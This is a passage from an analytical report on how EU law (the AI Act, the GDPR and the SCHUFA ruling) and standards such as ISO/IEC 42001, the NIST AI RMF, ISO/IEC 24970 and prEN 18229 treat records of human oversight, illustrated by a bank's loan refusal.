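A market surveillance authority might well accept that reply for a particular loan system, especially if the bank could not monitor the system properly without knowing who had used it. But the decision would rest on that system's purpose, and would not make the operator's identifier mandatory for every high-risk system. The Act also refers to traceability in "the functioning" of the system, which describes the software more naturally than the employee who reviews its output.

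Driouich and colleagues tested the software on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, and it scored 0.831 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly reported problems. Two experts had prepared the correct answers by following the software's own definitions, so the score indicates how well the software applies those definitions and is not evidence that they match the law. Only one of the nine systems had the log-structure problem. The five types of problem in the human oversight group cover matters such as an inadequate interface, a missing override function and poorly informed staff, but none is a missing record of what overseers did.

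*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) also goes beyond the Act's text. It states that Article 18 requires providers to retain automatic logs, and that records must include model versions and dataset histories. Article 18 covers the five kinds of document described above, while the duty to retain logs is in Article 19. Model versions and dataset histories may belong in a provider's technical documentation, but neither article requires logs to include them.

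The text supports the narrower reading. Outside remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires a system to be able to log relevant events but does not specify which fields the log must contain. A provider would still be wise to include an operator identifier, and an auditor should check for one without assuming that the law requires it.

The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, which include the rules on logging and oversight. These guidelines could change what the rules require in practice, but the draft guidelines of May 2026 dealt only with which systems count as high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). European standards bodies are drafting standards on logging and oversight that may specify which fields to record.

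### Human involvement under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies to the loan decision, regardless of when the AI Act's rules begin. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

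The word "solely" makes the human contribution important. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators wrote that a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also advised organisations to record in their data protection impact assessments how much human involvement there is and at what stage. That advice concerns the process as a whole, so following it would not produce a record of each review.

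Under the test, several of the investigator's questions about application 4711 become legal ones. The bank would need evidence that the officer had authority to grant the loan, was competent to judge it, and looked at more than the word "refuse". The GDPR also makes an organisation responsible for demonstrating that it complies, which would be hard for a bank that kept only the two log lines.

The AI Act's oversight rules partly grew out of the same concern. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces them to an expert group whose ethics guidelines drew on the right in Article 22 of the GDPR. But the two laws have different requirements, so a system could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act by giving a bank's officers every means to intervene, and the bank could still breach Article 22 if those officers approved every recommendation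 without reading it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA had produced only a score, and the lender had made the final choice, so the court had to determine whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

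The CJEU held that the score could itself be a decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract, according to the order reproduced by the law firm Michalsons. The court relied on the German judges' description of lending practice, in which a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding of fact. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that the involvement of bank staff did not stop the score from counting as a decision, because they followed the scores in almost every case.

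According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the CJEU also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so an individual does not have to invoke it. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether a national exemption permitted the scoring.

SCHUFA was an outside agency, so applying the court's reasoning to a bank that runs its own AI system would be a further step. The court also did not set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes too strong. If a court did extend the reasoning to such a bank, the pattern of past decisions would matter as much as the record of any one of them. For example, if the bank's system recommended 1,000 refusals in a month and its officers confirmed 990, an applicant could use that figure to argue that the recommendation was the real decision.

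The bank might answer that the officers agreed with the system after careful review. To support that, it would need records of what they examined in the 990 cases where they agreed. If officers recorded reasons only for overrides, those reasons would cover only the other ten cases.

### What AESIA advises organisations to keep

In December 2025 AESIA published guides to help companies comply with the AI Act, including one on records and one on human oversight. The guides are not legally binding, and the agency plans to update them as standards and EU guidance develop. They recommend more than the Act requires, though their advice on oversight records is uneven.

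The guide on records lists attributes that a record can contain, including the date and time of each action, the identity of the user or system that logged the event, the model version and its settings, the input and output, and relationships with other records. Organisations choose from the list according to what they need to prove. AESIA advises them to decide, for each measure they take against a risk, whether an event needs evidence, and to document that decision. Following this advice, a bank that treated human review as a safeguard against unfair refusals would consider whether to record each review, but could decide not to.

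The guide's best example for oversight concerns an AI system that helps an employer decide on promotions. The suggested record identifies the user behind each action and includes the assessors' scores and comments, the decision and its justification. A similar record of application 4711 would cover who acted and why, but it would still need a link to the officer's authority and a description of what the screen showed.

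The same guide has a section headed "Human oversight", but its example is less helpful. For a system that delivers insulin to diabetic patients, the suggested fields cover doses, blood glucose levels, alerts and other medical events, including changes in the dose a doctor prescribes. No field records who reviewed a dose proposed by the system or whether that person approved it. The section is mainly about detecting serious incidents, which is the deployer's task under Article 26(5), so the records are meant more to inform the overseer than to provide evidence about the overseer.

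AESIA's separate guide on oversight (2025) gives more direct advice. The system should record both what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did, whether that person approves each output beforehand or reviews it afterwards. An auditor could then compare the two to find and count the cases where the person overrode the system.

The log of application 4711 arguably follows this advice already, since it records both the recommendation and the confirmation. The advice adds little when the two actions agree and would help most when they differ, because a difference shows that someone intervened.

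The oversight guide also proposes testing overseers with a method it calls "forced error". The system produces some deliberately wrong outputs, and the deployer examines how the overseers respond. The insulin system, for example, might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor should notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. AESIA restricts the method to test environments because using it in live operation could cause real errors.

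Such a test could supply evidence that the two recorded actions cannot, because the organisers know in advance which outputs are wrong. A bank could plant ten unjustified refusals among ordinary test cases and count how many its officers caught. A good result would show that the officers could detect those errors under test conditions, though they might be less careful with real applications on a busy morning. The guide ends with a list of 32 documents that providers and deployers can prepare, which includes a manual for the forced-error function but not the test results.

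## What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework produce

The AI Act mostly lets the organisations that must comply with it decide what an oversight record contains, so a bank might look for guidance in the standards on managing AI. The main one is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It covers any organisation that provides or uses AI, so the bank that refused application 4711 and the company that supplied its loan system could both adopt it. An independent body can certify that an organisation follows the standard, and some frontier AI developers are certified.

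The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO's *Information technology*, 2023). In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved that text unchanged as a European standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a bank to keep many documents about how it manages AI, but the bank's own choices determine whether any of them show what the loan officer did at 10:14:17.

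### How a management-system standard works

An organisation that adopts a management-system standard sets its own rules within a common structure, and an auditor checks whether it keeps to them. For the loan system, the main steps under ISO/IEC 42001 might look like this:

1. Senior managers adopt an AI policy.
2. Risk staff identify a danger, such as the system refusing people who could repay.
3. The bank chooses a control, meaning a measure that reduces the risk. Here, a loan officer reviews each refusal.
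4. The bank compares its controls with a reference list in the standard. It writes a "statement of applicability", which sets out the controls it considers necessary and its reasons for including or excluding each one.
5. Managers approve a plan for carrying out the controls and accept the remaining risk.
6. Loan officers carry out the reviews, and the bank monitors whether the control is effective.
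7. Internal auditors and senior managers check the whole arrangement and correct failures.

Every step produces documents, but most describe the bank's arrangements in general. A record of application 4711 could come only from the sixth step or from an audit that happened to select it.

### Requirements in clauses 7.5, 8 and 9

ISO standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 are mostly "shall" sentences, with explanatory notes.

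Clause 7.5 covers "documented information", which includes procedures and records in any format. An organisation must keep the documents the standard requires and any others it considers necessary for an effective management system. It must identify these documents suitably, for example by title, date or author, protect them from loss of integrity, and control how long it keeps them. If the bank had decided to create a record of the officer's review, these rules would improve it.

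Clause 8.1 gives an auditor the best grounds for demanding such a record. It requires the organisation to have documents available "to the extent necessary to have confidence" that it carried out its processes as planned. If the bank planned for an officer to review every refusal, the auditor could argue that it needs some evidence of each review. The bank could reply that training records and a monthly spot check give it enough confidence, and the clause does not settle the disagreement.

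The same clause requires the bank to monitor whether its controls are effective. ISO/IEC 42001 defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so the assessment depends on what the bank planned. The two log lines on application 4711 count as a success if the planned result is that an officer confirms every refusal. But if officers are meant to catch unjustified refusals, the bank also has to find out which refusals were unjustified.

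Clause 9 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide what to monitor, how and when, and to keep evidence of the results. The organisation must also carry out internal audits and management reviews. These activities produce monitoring reports, audit reports and records of management decisions. A bank could include the number of times staff overrode the AI in its monitoring reports, but it could equally report only error rates and complaints.

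Two other clauses require documents that would help the investigator. Clause 7.2 requires evidence that people whose work affects the organisation's AI performance are competent, which could include the officer's training record. Clause 10.2 requires a record of each failure to meet a requirement and of the action that followed. If an officer confirmed refusals without the prescribed review, the bank would have to record the failure only once someone had noticed it.

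### Controls and guidance in Annexes A and B

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 reference controls, and Annex B gives guidance on each. Both are labelled "normative", which normally means binding, but organisations have some discretion in applying them. An organisation can leave out Annex A controls if it justifies the omissions, and it can design its own. It must consider the guidance in Annex B but can modify or replace it, and does not have to explain in its statement of applicability which guidance it followed.

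The phrase "human oversight" appears in none of the main clauses and none of the 38 controls. It appears only in the guidance.

| Control in Annex A | Requirement, if the organisation adopts the control | Related guidance in Annex B | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.3.2 Roles and responsibilities | Define and allocate AI roles | Human oversight is an area that can need a defined role | Role descriptions |
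| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Define and document what ongoing operation needs | Monitor errors, failures and performance | Monitoring plan |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Decide in which phases to keep logs, at least while the system is in use | Logs can include times of use, production data and outputs outside the intended range | Decision on logging, and the logs |
| A.8.2 Information for users | Give users the information they need | This can include how and when to override the system | User instructions |
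| A.9.2 Processes for responsible use | Define and document the processes | Consider required approvals, costs and legal requirements | Procedure for use |
| A.9.3 Objectives for responsible use | Identify and document the objectives | Human reviewers can check outputs, with authority to override | Statement of objectives |
| A.9.4 Intended use | Ensure that use follows the intended purpose and documentation | Keep logs or other documents that can demonstrate this | Logs or other documents |

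The literal text of the control on event logs requires an organization to decide when to keep them but does not specify what they must contain. The guidance gives examples of content, but none identifies a user or describes anything a person did. These examples are not exhaustive, so a bank could log both. It could also leave the two lines on application 4711 as they are and point out that they contain a time and an output.

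The guidance on responsible use comes closest to the loan officer's work. It suggests having human reviewers with authority to override the system, and recommends that they be trained and understand the system's instructions. This is a good arrangement for oversight, but the guidance does not recommend keeping a record of each review.

The guidance on intended use is a better basis for such a record. Annex B recommends keeping logs or other documents that can demonstrate that use follows the intended purpose. If the supplier's instructions require a person to review every refusal, a record of the officer's review would demonstrate this. However, Annex B only recommends keeping these documents, and the recommendation's effect on oversight depends on the supplier's instructions.

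*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* lists seven practical checks for human agency and oversight, but only one cites ISO/IEC 42001. That check concerns whether the organisation has defined and documented its governance of AI. The checks for manual override and for tamper-evident logs of the system's actions and decisions draw on other sources.

### A certification audit

Auditors usually begin certification by reviewing the organisation's documents to see whether it is ready. They then interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether practice matches the documents. Shorter surveillance audits follow, normally once a year, with a full recertification after three years.

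Suppose the bank's procedure reads, "A loan officer confirms every refusal before the applicant is informed." The auditor selects 25 of last month's 1,000 refusals and finds that the log shows a confirmation for each, timed earlier than the letter to the applicant, so the bank has followed its procedure. If the procedure had also required officers to record their reasons, all 25 entries would have failed for lacking them. A bank can therefore make an audit easier to pass by requiring less in its procedure.

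A demanding auditor could seek evidence beyond the confirmations, as financial auditors are expected to do under the PCAOB's guidance. But ISO/IEC 42001 does not prescribe a method for testing a human review, so another auditor might accept the confirmations alone.

Sampling also limits what an audit can detect. If officers had failed to confirm 50 of the 1,000 refusals, a random sample of 25 would miss all 50 more than a quarter of the time (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). The sample would have only a 2.5 percent chance of including application 4711.

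The bodies that carry out these audits must meet ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), as well as the general rules for certifying management systems. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI or perform their internal audits. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. The audit team must know all the controls in Annex A and how organisations implement them. The required knowledge also covers risk, data quality, relevant law and the client's business, but not how people behave when they supervise automated systems.

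One of these requirements would be useful after a complaint. If there are signs of an incident with serious negative effects on people, the audit team must be able to trace those signs to the relevant part of the management system. If several applicants showed that the bank had wrongly refused them, auditors should be able to connect the refusals to a cause such as poor training. They would be looking for a weakness in the bank's arrangements rather than establishing what happened in one case.

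Before the audit, the certifier must also ask whether the client will withhold any confidential records, including records of how well its controls work. If the certifier decides that it cannot audit the system adequately without them, the audit must wait until the client arranges access. Otherwise the audit can go ahead, so a certificate does not guarantee that the auditors saw any loan files.

The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also make clear that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so the bank could not use it to market its loan system as certified. The certificate would show an investigator that a certifier had found the bank's management system to conform within a stated scope, but not that anyone had properly reviewed application 4711.

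The certificate could still lead the investigator to better evidence. The statement of applicability would show whether the bank had adopted the control on event logs, and the investigator could then request the lending procedure, the officer's training record and the internal audit reports. However, the bank does not have to state which guidance it followed, so the statement might not show whether the logs were meant to cover what officers did.

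### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify organisations against it. The framework groups its outcomes into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The wording here is from version 1.0 (January 2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, but the outcomes on oversight do not concern those subjects.

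A NIST crosswalk, a table that matches the framework's outcomes to parts of ISO/IEC 42001, sets out the outcomes that matter most for the loan officer:

| Outcome | What the organisation should have | Likely document |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3.2 | Policies that define and distinguish roles in human-AI work and oversight | Policy and role descriptions |
| Map 3.5 | Oversight processes that it has defined, assessed and documented | Oversight procedure and an assessment of it |
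| Measure 2.4 | Monitoring of the system's behaviour in production | Monitoring results |
| Measure 3.3 | Ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes | Complaints and appeals procedure |
| Manage 2.4 | Means of disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and people responsible for doing so | Shutdown procedure and list of responsibilities |
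| Manage 4.1 | Monitoring plans in operation, with mechanisms for appeal and override | Monitoring plan, and perhaps records of overrides |

Map 3.5 is more direct than any requirement in ISO/IEC 42001, because it names human oversight and expects the organisation to assess it. A bank could assess its oversight with a forced-error test of the kind AESIA proposes or by having a manager read and approve the procedure, and Map 3.5 does not distinguish between the two.

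Manage 4.1 comes closest to requiring a record of an oversight action. A bank with an override button and an appeals desk would have the mechanisms this outcome calls for, and it would be sensible to record their use. But the outcome does not specify what to record, and application 4711 involved no override.

The crosswalk also links the guidance on event logs to three outcomes, which concern monitoring a system in production, evaluating its safety, and tracking risks that are hard to measure. It does not link that guidance to Govern 3.2 or Map 3.5. It links Map 3.5 to guidance on design processes, technical documentation and information for users. On this reading, the evidence about oversight is the documents that describe it, since logs are treated as evidence about the system.

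An auditor should check the crosswalk's references against the published standard, because NIST prepared the crosswalk from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, the entry for Govern 3.2 gives B.3.2 the title "Management review inputs", but B.3.2 in the published standard covers roles and responsibilities.

### EN 18286 and its legal status

ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard, but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act's final text. The European standards bodies wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system that Article 17 requires from providers of high-risk systems.

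CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that EN 18286, the first standard supporting the Act, had been published. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it. Smith expected this step to give providers who follow the standard a presumption of conformity with Article 17. That would help the loan system's supplier show that it manages quality properly. It would not establish that the system meets the logging and oversight requirements of Articles 12 and 14, or that the bank has fulfilled its own duties as deployer.

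CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 in that it defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. An auditor can therefore measure a provider against the law as well as the provider's own objectives. The draft also expands the definition of documented information to include evidence of compliance.

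The draft may do little to improve records of oversight. It has clauses on documented information, operation and monitoring, monitoring after sale, and serious incidents, but none specifically on human oversight. The AI Act does not prescribe a record of the officer's review, so a provider can meet the Act's requirements without designing one.

### The case for leaving record content open

ISO/IEC 42001 deliberately leaves these choices to organisations. Its introduction says it avoids specific guidance on management processes, and a note to clause 7.5 says the amount of documentation will vary with an organisation's size, activities and staff. A single list of compulsory fields would probably require too little detail for some organisations and too much for others. A hospital that uses AI to mark bleeding on head scans may need to know exactly which images a radiologist examined, while a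 shop that uses AI to suggest recipes may need no record of human review.

Detailed records can also harm the people they describe. A log of every page that a loan officer opens can be used to monitor staff, and it may copy an applicant's personal data into another file. A bank has to weigh these risks against the value of the evidence, and the right balance will differ between uses of AI.

An organisation can also use the standard to commit itself to a strong record. Clause 6.1.3 requires it to identify any controls that it needs beyond those in Annex A. The bank could write this one:

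> For each recommended refusal, the system records the officer's identity and current assignment, the documents the officer opened, the version of the lending rules, the choices on the screen, the officer's decision and reason, and the time the decision took effect.

Once the bank decides this control is necessary, ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to carry the control out and monitor whether it works. Internal auditors must check whether the bank meets its own requirements, and a certifier would have grounds to report a failure if the record of application 4711 lacked the officer's assignment. The record would contain information on all five of the investigator's questions, although evidence that a document was opened would not prove that it was read.

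This possibility does not refute Janssen's claim that no current framework produces an adequate record by itself, because the bank would have supplied the categories and links, and ISO/IEC 42001 would only have held the bank to them. Janssen's test is arguably a poor measure of a management-system standard, which is meant to make organisations set and follow their own rules. But someone who knows only that a bank is certified cannot tell whether it wrote the strong control or one that requires only a click.

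### Two certified banks

Suppose two banks, Northbank and Southbank, use the same loan system and both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Each refuses an applicant after the system makes the same recommendation, and an investigator asks both banks for their evidence.

| Question | Northbank | Southbank |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | A shared branch account | A named officer with a personal login |
| On what authority? | A general job description | A link to the officer's current assignment |
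| Having seen what? | No entry | A list of the documents opened |
| Under which policy version? | No entry, but the bank archives old policies by date | The version number |
| With what power to decide otherwise? | A user manual that describes an override button | The choices on the officer's screen |

Both banks could pass their audits if each had persuaded its auditor that its procedures were adequate and had followed them. The investigator could answer most questions about Southbank's refusal from one record. For Northbank, the investigator would have to gather several documents and assume that the general arrangements were working that morning, and might never find out who clicked.

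The banks' statistics might not be comparable either. Suppose that in one month each bank's system recommends refusing 1,000 loan applications. At each bank, officers approve 20 of them anyway and send 60 back for more information. Northbank counts an override only when an officer approves the loan, so it reports a rate of 2 percent. Southbank counts every recommendation an officer did not accept, so it reports 8 percent. The officers behaved identically, but a regulator who saw only the two rates might conclude that Southbank's officers were four times as willing to challenge the system.

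Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to design its risk assessments so that repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". The standard has no similar rule for records of what overseers do, and the rule on risk assessments does not require two organisations to use the same method. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* describes a wider version of this problem, in which regulators need comparable evidence to learn from experience, but the evidence for checking compliance remains fragmented across organisations, disciplines and uses of AI.

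The certificates do allow some comparison. Both banks must check their controls against the same Annex A, so their statements of applicability could show that one adopted the control on event logs and the other excluded it. Comparing what their officers did would require a common definition of an override and a common set of fields in the records. A regulator, a trade association or a technical standard on logging, such as ISO/IEC 24970, could supply these.

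## What the new logging and human-oversight standards specify

ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, partly meets that need. Its November 2025 draft gives a "user override event" as an example of what a log entry can record. For the AI Act, the draft European standards prEN 18229-1 and prEN 18229-3 cover logging and human oversight respectively. Together, these texts name several oversight actions and set requirements for the means of performing them. Outside remote biometric identification, however, their public parts do not require anyone to record each action together with the overseer's authority, the information on the screen and the time available.

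### Status of the texts

Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. A project page from the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), uses the designation ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests publication in 2026, but lists the European version as a final draft. The comment period ran until 27 July for prEN 18229-1, according to the Serbian standards body ISS (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), and until 7 October for prEN 18229-3, according to DIN (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

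A standards catalogue lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970. If the standards bodies keep to these dates, providers of credit-scoring systems will have about six months with the final texts before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to them.

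Standards bodies sell the full texts and publish extracts free of charge:

| Text | Stage | Free extract |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability | Published April 2024 | Contents, introduction and definitions |
| ISO/IEC 24970, logging | Final draft, spring 2026 | Contents, and the November 2025 draft as far as clause 6.2 |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Draft, May 2026 | Contents, and the draft as far as clause 5.2.2 |
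| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Draft, August 2026 | Contents |
| ISO/IEC 42105, human oversight | Draft, November 2025 | Scope |

Committees revise drafts in response to comments, so an auditor should check each clause against the published edition.

### The parts of a log entry

In the ISO/IEC 24970 draft, a log entry can have five components: a timestamp, a source identifier, an event code, a payload and a severity indicator. The source identifier shows which component, system, user or outside observer generated the entry. The payload holds the main content, such as the system's input and output. The event code classifies what happened, and the draft's examples are errors, inferences and user overrides.

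Under the draft, users, operators and auditors can create log entries by hand, for example through an override or annotation that becomes an entry. The draft also lists user overrides among the interactions from which a system can collect log data.

Suppose a loan officer grants application 4712 although the system recommended refusing it. An entry with all five components might look like this:

| Component | Entry |
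|---|---|
| Timestamp | 10:21:40 |
| Source identifier | Loan desk, user 64 |
| Event code | User override event |
| Payload | Application 4712; system output: refuse; officer's decision: grant |
| Severity | Medium |

This is better evidence than the two lines on application 4711. The payload shows both the recommendation and the officer's decision, and a program could count such entries across several banks if they all used the same code.

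But a "user" may be anyone with a login. As with the Free and Locked histories, the entry would look the same if user 64's assignment had lapsed and the software hadn't checked it.

The draft leaves the payload's contents open, so the bank could include the officer's assignment, the documents she opened and the version of the lending rules, or leave them all out. Even the five components are optional, because the draft introduces them with "can".

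The examples also cover disagreement but not agreement. If an officer confirmed a refusal after an hour of careful study, the bank or the provider would have to create its own event code to record it.

### Logging triggered by human oversight

Clause 7 of the draft divides the triggers for logging into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operation includes software errors, unusual inputs and user requests. Automated monitoring includes the detection of attacks, unwanted bias and model drift. For human oversight, covered in Clause 7.4, VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists interventions by users or operators as the triggers. The catalogue's summary also lists audits.

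Clause 7.4 adds a category that Article 12 of the AI Act does not have. The clause takes up less than a page, and DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the contents page of the German edition, shows no subdivisions in it, compared with six for operation and five for automated monitoring. That leaves little room for separate rules on approving, rejecting, escalating and stopping.

If only interventions trigger an entry, the officer's confirmation of application 4711 might not trigger one, because she let the recommendation stand. The system could still log her click as part of its ordinary operation, but nothing would mark it as an act of oversight.

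Clause 6.1 comes closer to requiring a record of each oversight action. It requires logging of events that the system's controllers cause or observe, and the draft defines a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent that performs a control". On its own, this would require the loan system to log every override by an authorised officer. Under the next sentence, however, organisations are to select the relevant events according to risk, including "the most effective and efficient way to manage the risk". A provider could therefore argue that overrides have no bearing on the risks it has identified.

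The provider of the loan system would struggle to make that argument if its own risk documents listed human review as a safeguard against unfair refusals. Clause 5.8 also requires the technical documentation, where applicable, to justify the criteria for choosing which events to log and to specify any interaction with human controllers. An auditor who found no overrides in the log could look for the written justification and challenge it. Article 12 does not require a comparable justification.

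The draft also covers links between entries, which are the relations in Janssen's criterion. Logging functions must make it possible to trace connections between events and log entries when those connections are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's intended purpose, and technically feasible. A provider could comply by linking each override to the recommendation it replaced. The rule does not list the links a log needs, so whether the provider must also link the override to the officer's assignment depends on the provider's assessment of the risk.

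### Required information and the information model

Clause 8 has separate parts for required and recommended information, but VDE's summary combines them. According to the summary, the clause covers error details, such as codes, severity and context, and how the system handles errors, including retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery. It also covers timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs.

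Most of this information would help an engineer find out why software failed. A user ID would help the investigator learn who clicked "confirm", although a provider might omit it on privacy grounds. VDE's list doesn't include the officer's authority, what her screen showed or when the refusal took effect. It is unclear whether timestamps are required, because VDE includes them in what logs must capture, while clause 6.2 only recommends them for entries about events.

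Annex A contains an information model with a sample data structure for log entries, which could give banks a common way to record overrides. But the annex is "informative", so an organisation can conform to the standard without using it. VDE describes the model as a sample that organisations can adapt, and notes that the standard does not impose a fixed schema. Two providers could therefore both follow ISO/IEC 24970 and produce logs that a program could not compare without translation. The technical documentation must specify the log's data structures, where applicable, so an investigator could still find out what each provider's codes meant.

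*AI system logging*, a page from the British standards body BSI, set out an early and more ambitious proposal for a standard, based on the November 2022 draft of the AI Act. The standard would have defined both the form and the meaning of log entries, with schemas that software could read. The proposer saw benefits in working with ISO's committee on archives and records management on matters such as the evidential value of logs, and suggested that a shared schema and a supporting open-source library could lower the cost of compliance for small companies.

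The introduction to the November 2025 draft gives reasons for a looser approach. Developers often cannot tell what is worth logging until a system is running, and the answer changes as users and conditions change. Logging is also costly and can slow a system down. These are good reasons not to prescribe one list of technical events to log for every AI system.

These are weaker reasons for leaving oversight actions undefined. Hospitals and banks use very different software, but both need to know who approved, overrode or stopped something and on what authority. A standard could define a short list of fields for such actions and keep the list of technical events flexible. ISO and IEC are already doing something similar for incidents. NIST's *Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* describes a working draft, ISO/IEC 25870, with a target date of October 2027,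 that will provide data elements for incident reports by any organisation that provides or uses AI.

### Engaging and transferring control

ISO/IEC 24970 takes several definitions from ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). A control point is a part of a system's interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch. A controller takes over a set of control points in an engagement of control and releases them in a disengagement. A transfer of control is a change of controller.

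Suppose an AI system runs the cranes at a port and a remote operator can take over. A log that used these terms might read:

```
09:14:02   crane 3   engagement of control      operator 12
09:14:09   crane 3   hoist stopped              operator 12
09:16:40   crane 3   disengagement of control   operator 12
```

By definition, a transfer of control does not require the operator to use the controls, so the log records the period in which the operator could act separately from the moment the operator did act. Without the middle line, the log would show that the operator held the controls for more than two and a half minutes and did nothing. If the log also contained the time of the alarm, an investigator could work out how quickly the operator took over. Together, these entries would largely establish whether a person could have intervened.

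The terms fit the loan case less well. The officer has the buttons on her screen all day, so she does not take over the loan system and hand it back. An "engagement" entry would probably record only that she had logged in that morning.

Such an entry also would not prove that she had authority. The definition of a controller includes the word "authorized", so the software's "controller" label presupposes the authority that the investigator needs to establish. The label would not even prove that a person was in charge, because TS 8200 allows the controller to be an external agent other than a person.

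TS 8200 defines two more terms that would be useful in records of oversight. "Span of control" means the control points on which someone can act for a specific purpose, so recording it could show which options the officer had. "Cost of control" includes the time a control takes. The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 defines neither term.

TS 8200 also covers testing, and its annexes give examples of the resulting documents. Those documents would show whether the controls worked in a test. An investigator could use them to check that an override button could stop a refusal, but not to find out whether anyone had used it in practice.

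### Traceability in prEN 18229-1

According to Smith, ISO and IEC write the technical specification, and the European bodies relate it to the AI Act. prEN 18229-1 therefore lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so some or all of the international standard's content becomes part of the European standard's requirements. The European standard would become a harmonised standard once the Official Journal cited it.

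The CEN draft defines traceability as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. A note narrows this for the purposes of Article 12, where traceability means that the automatic logs must contain enough for an authority or the provider to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The authority or provider can then verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

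A log of application 4711 could meet this description without recording anything about the loan officer. It would only have to show that the approved version of the software had assessed an ordinary loan application within the limits the provider set.

An investigator could argue that the logs should cover the officer's review, because the term "intended purpose" includes the conditions of use in the provider's instructions. If those instructions require a person to review each refusal, a refusal without review arguably falls outside the intended purpose, and the logs should show that. The argument is reasonable, but the note refers to how "the system was functioning", and a court could hold that a careless review is the bank's failing rather than the system's.

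The draft's definition of an event is more promising because it covers any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. A bank's software could therefore log that two hours had passed without anyone reviewing a refusal. Such entries would reveal missing oversight, which a log of completed actions does not show directly. However, none of the draft's own examples of events is something an overseer does. They concern sensor readings and other inputs, performance, security and data storage.

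The draft also makes the level of traceability depend on the hazards the provider has identified. The provider answers questions about these hazards, and some answers add requirements. For example, if any of the associated harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that the logs last long enough for someone to discover the harm and attribute it.

That rule could help an applicant who complains after the AI Act's six-month minimum has passed. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so discrimination in lending would qualify. The provider might argue that the harm is reversible because a bank can always reconsider a refusal, and the applicant might answer that the house she wanted has been sold to someone else. Even if she wins that argument, a longer retention period won't help her if the log never recorded the information she needs.

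Clause 5.5 of prEN 18229-1 groups the events to log by purpose: hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after sale, and support for the deployer's monitoring. Human oversight has no separate heading, so a rule on recording overrides would fit best under the deployer's monitoring.

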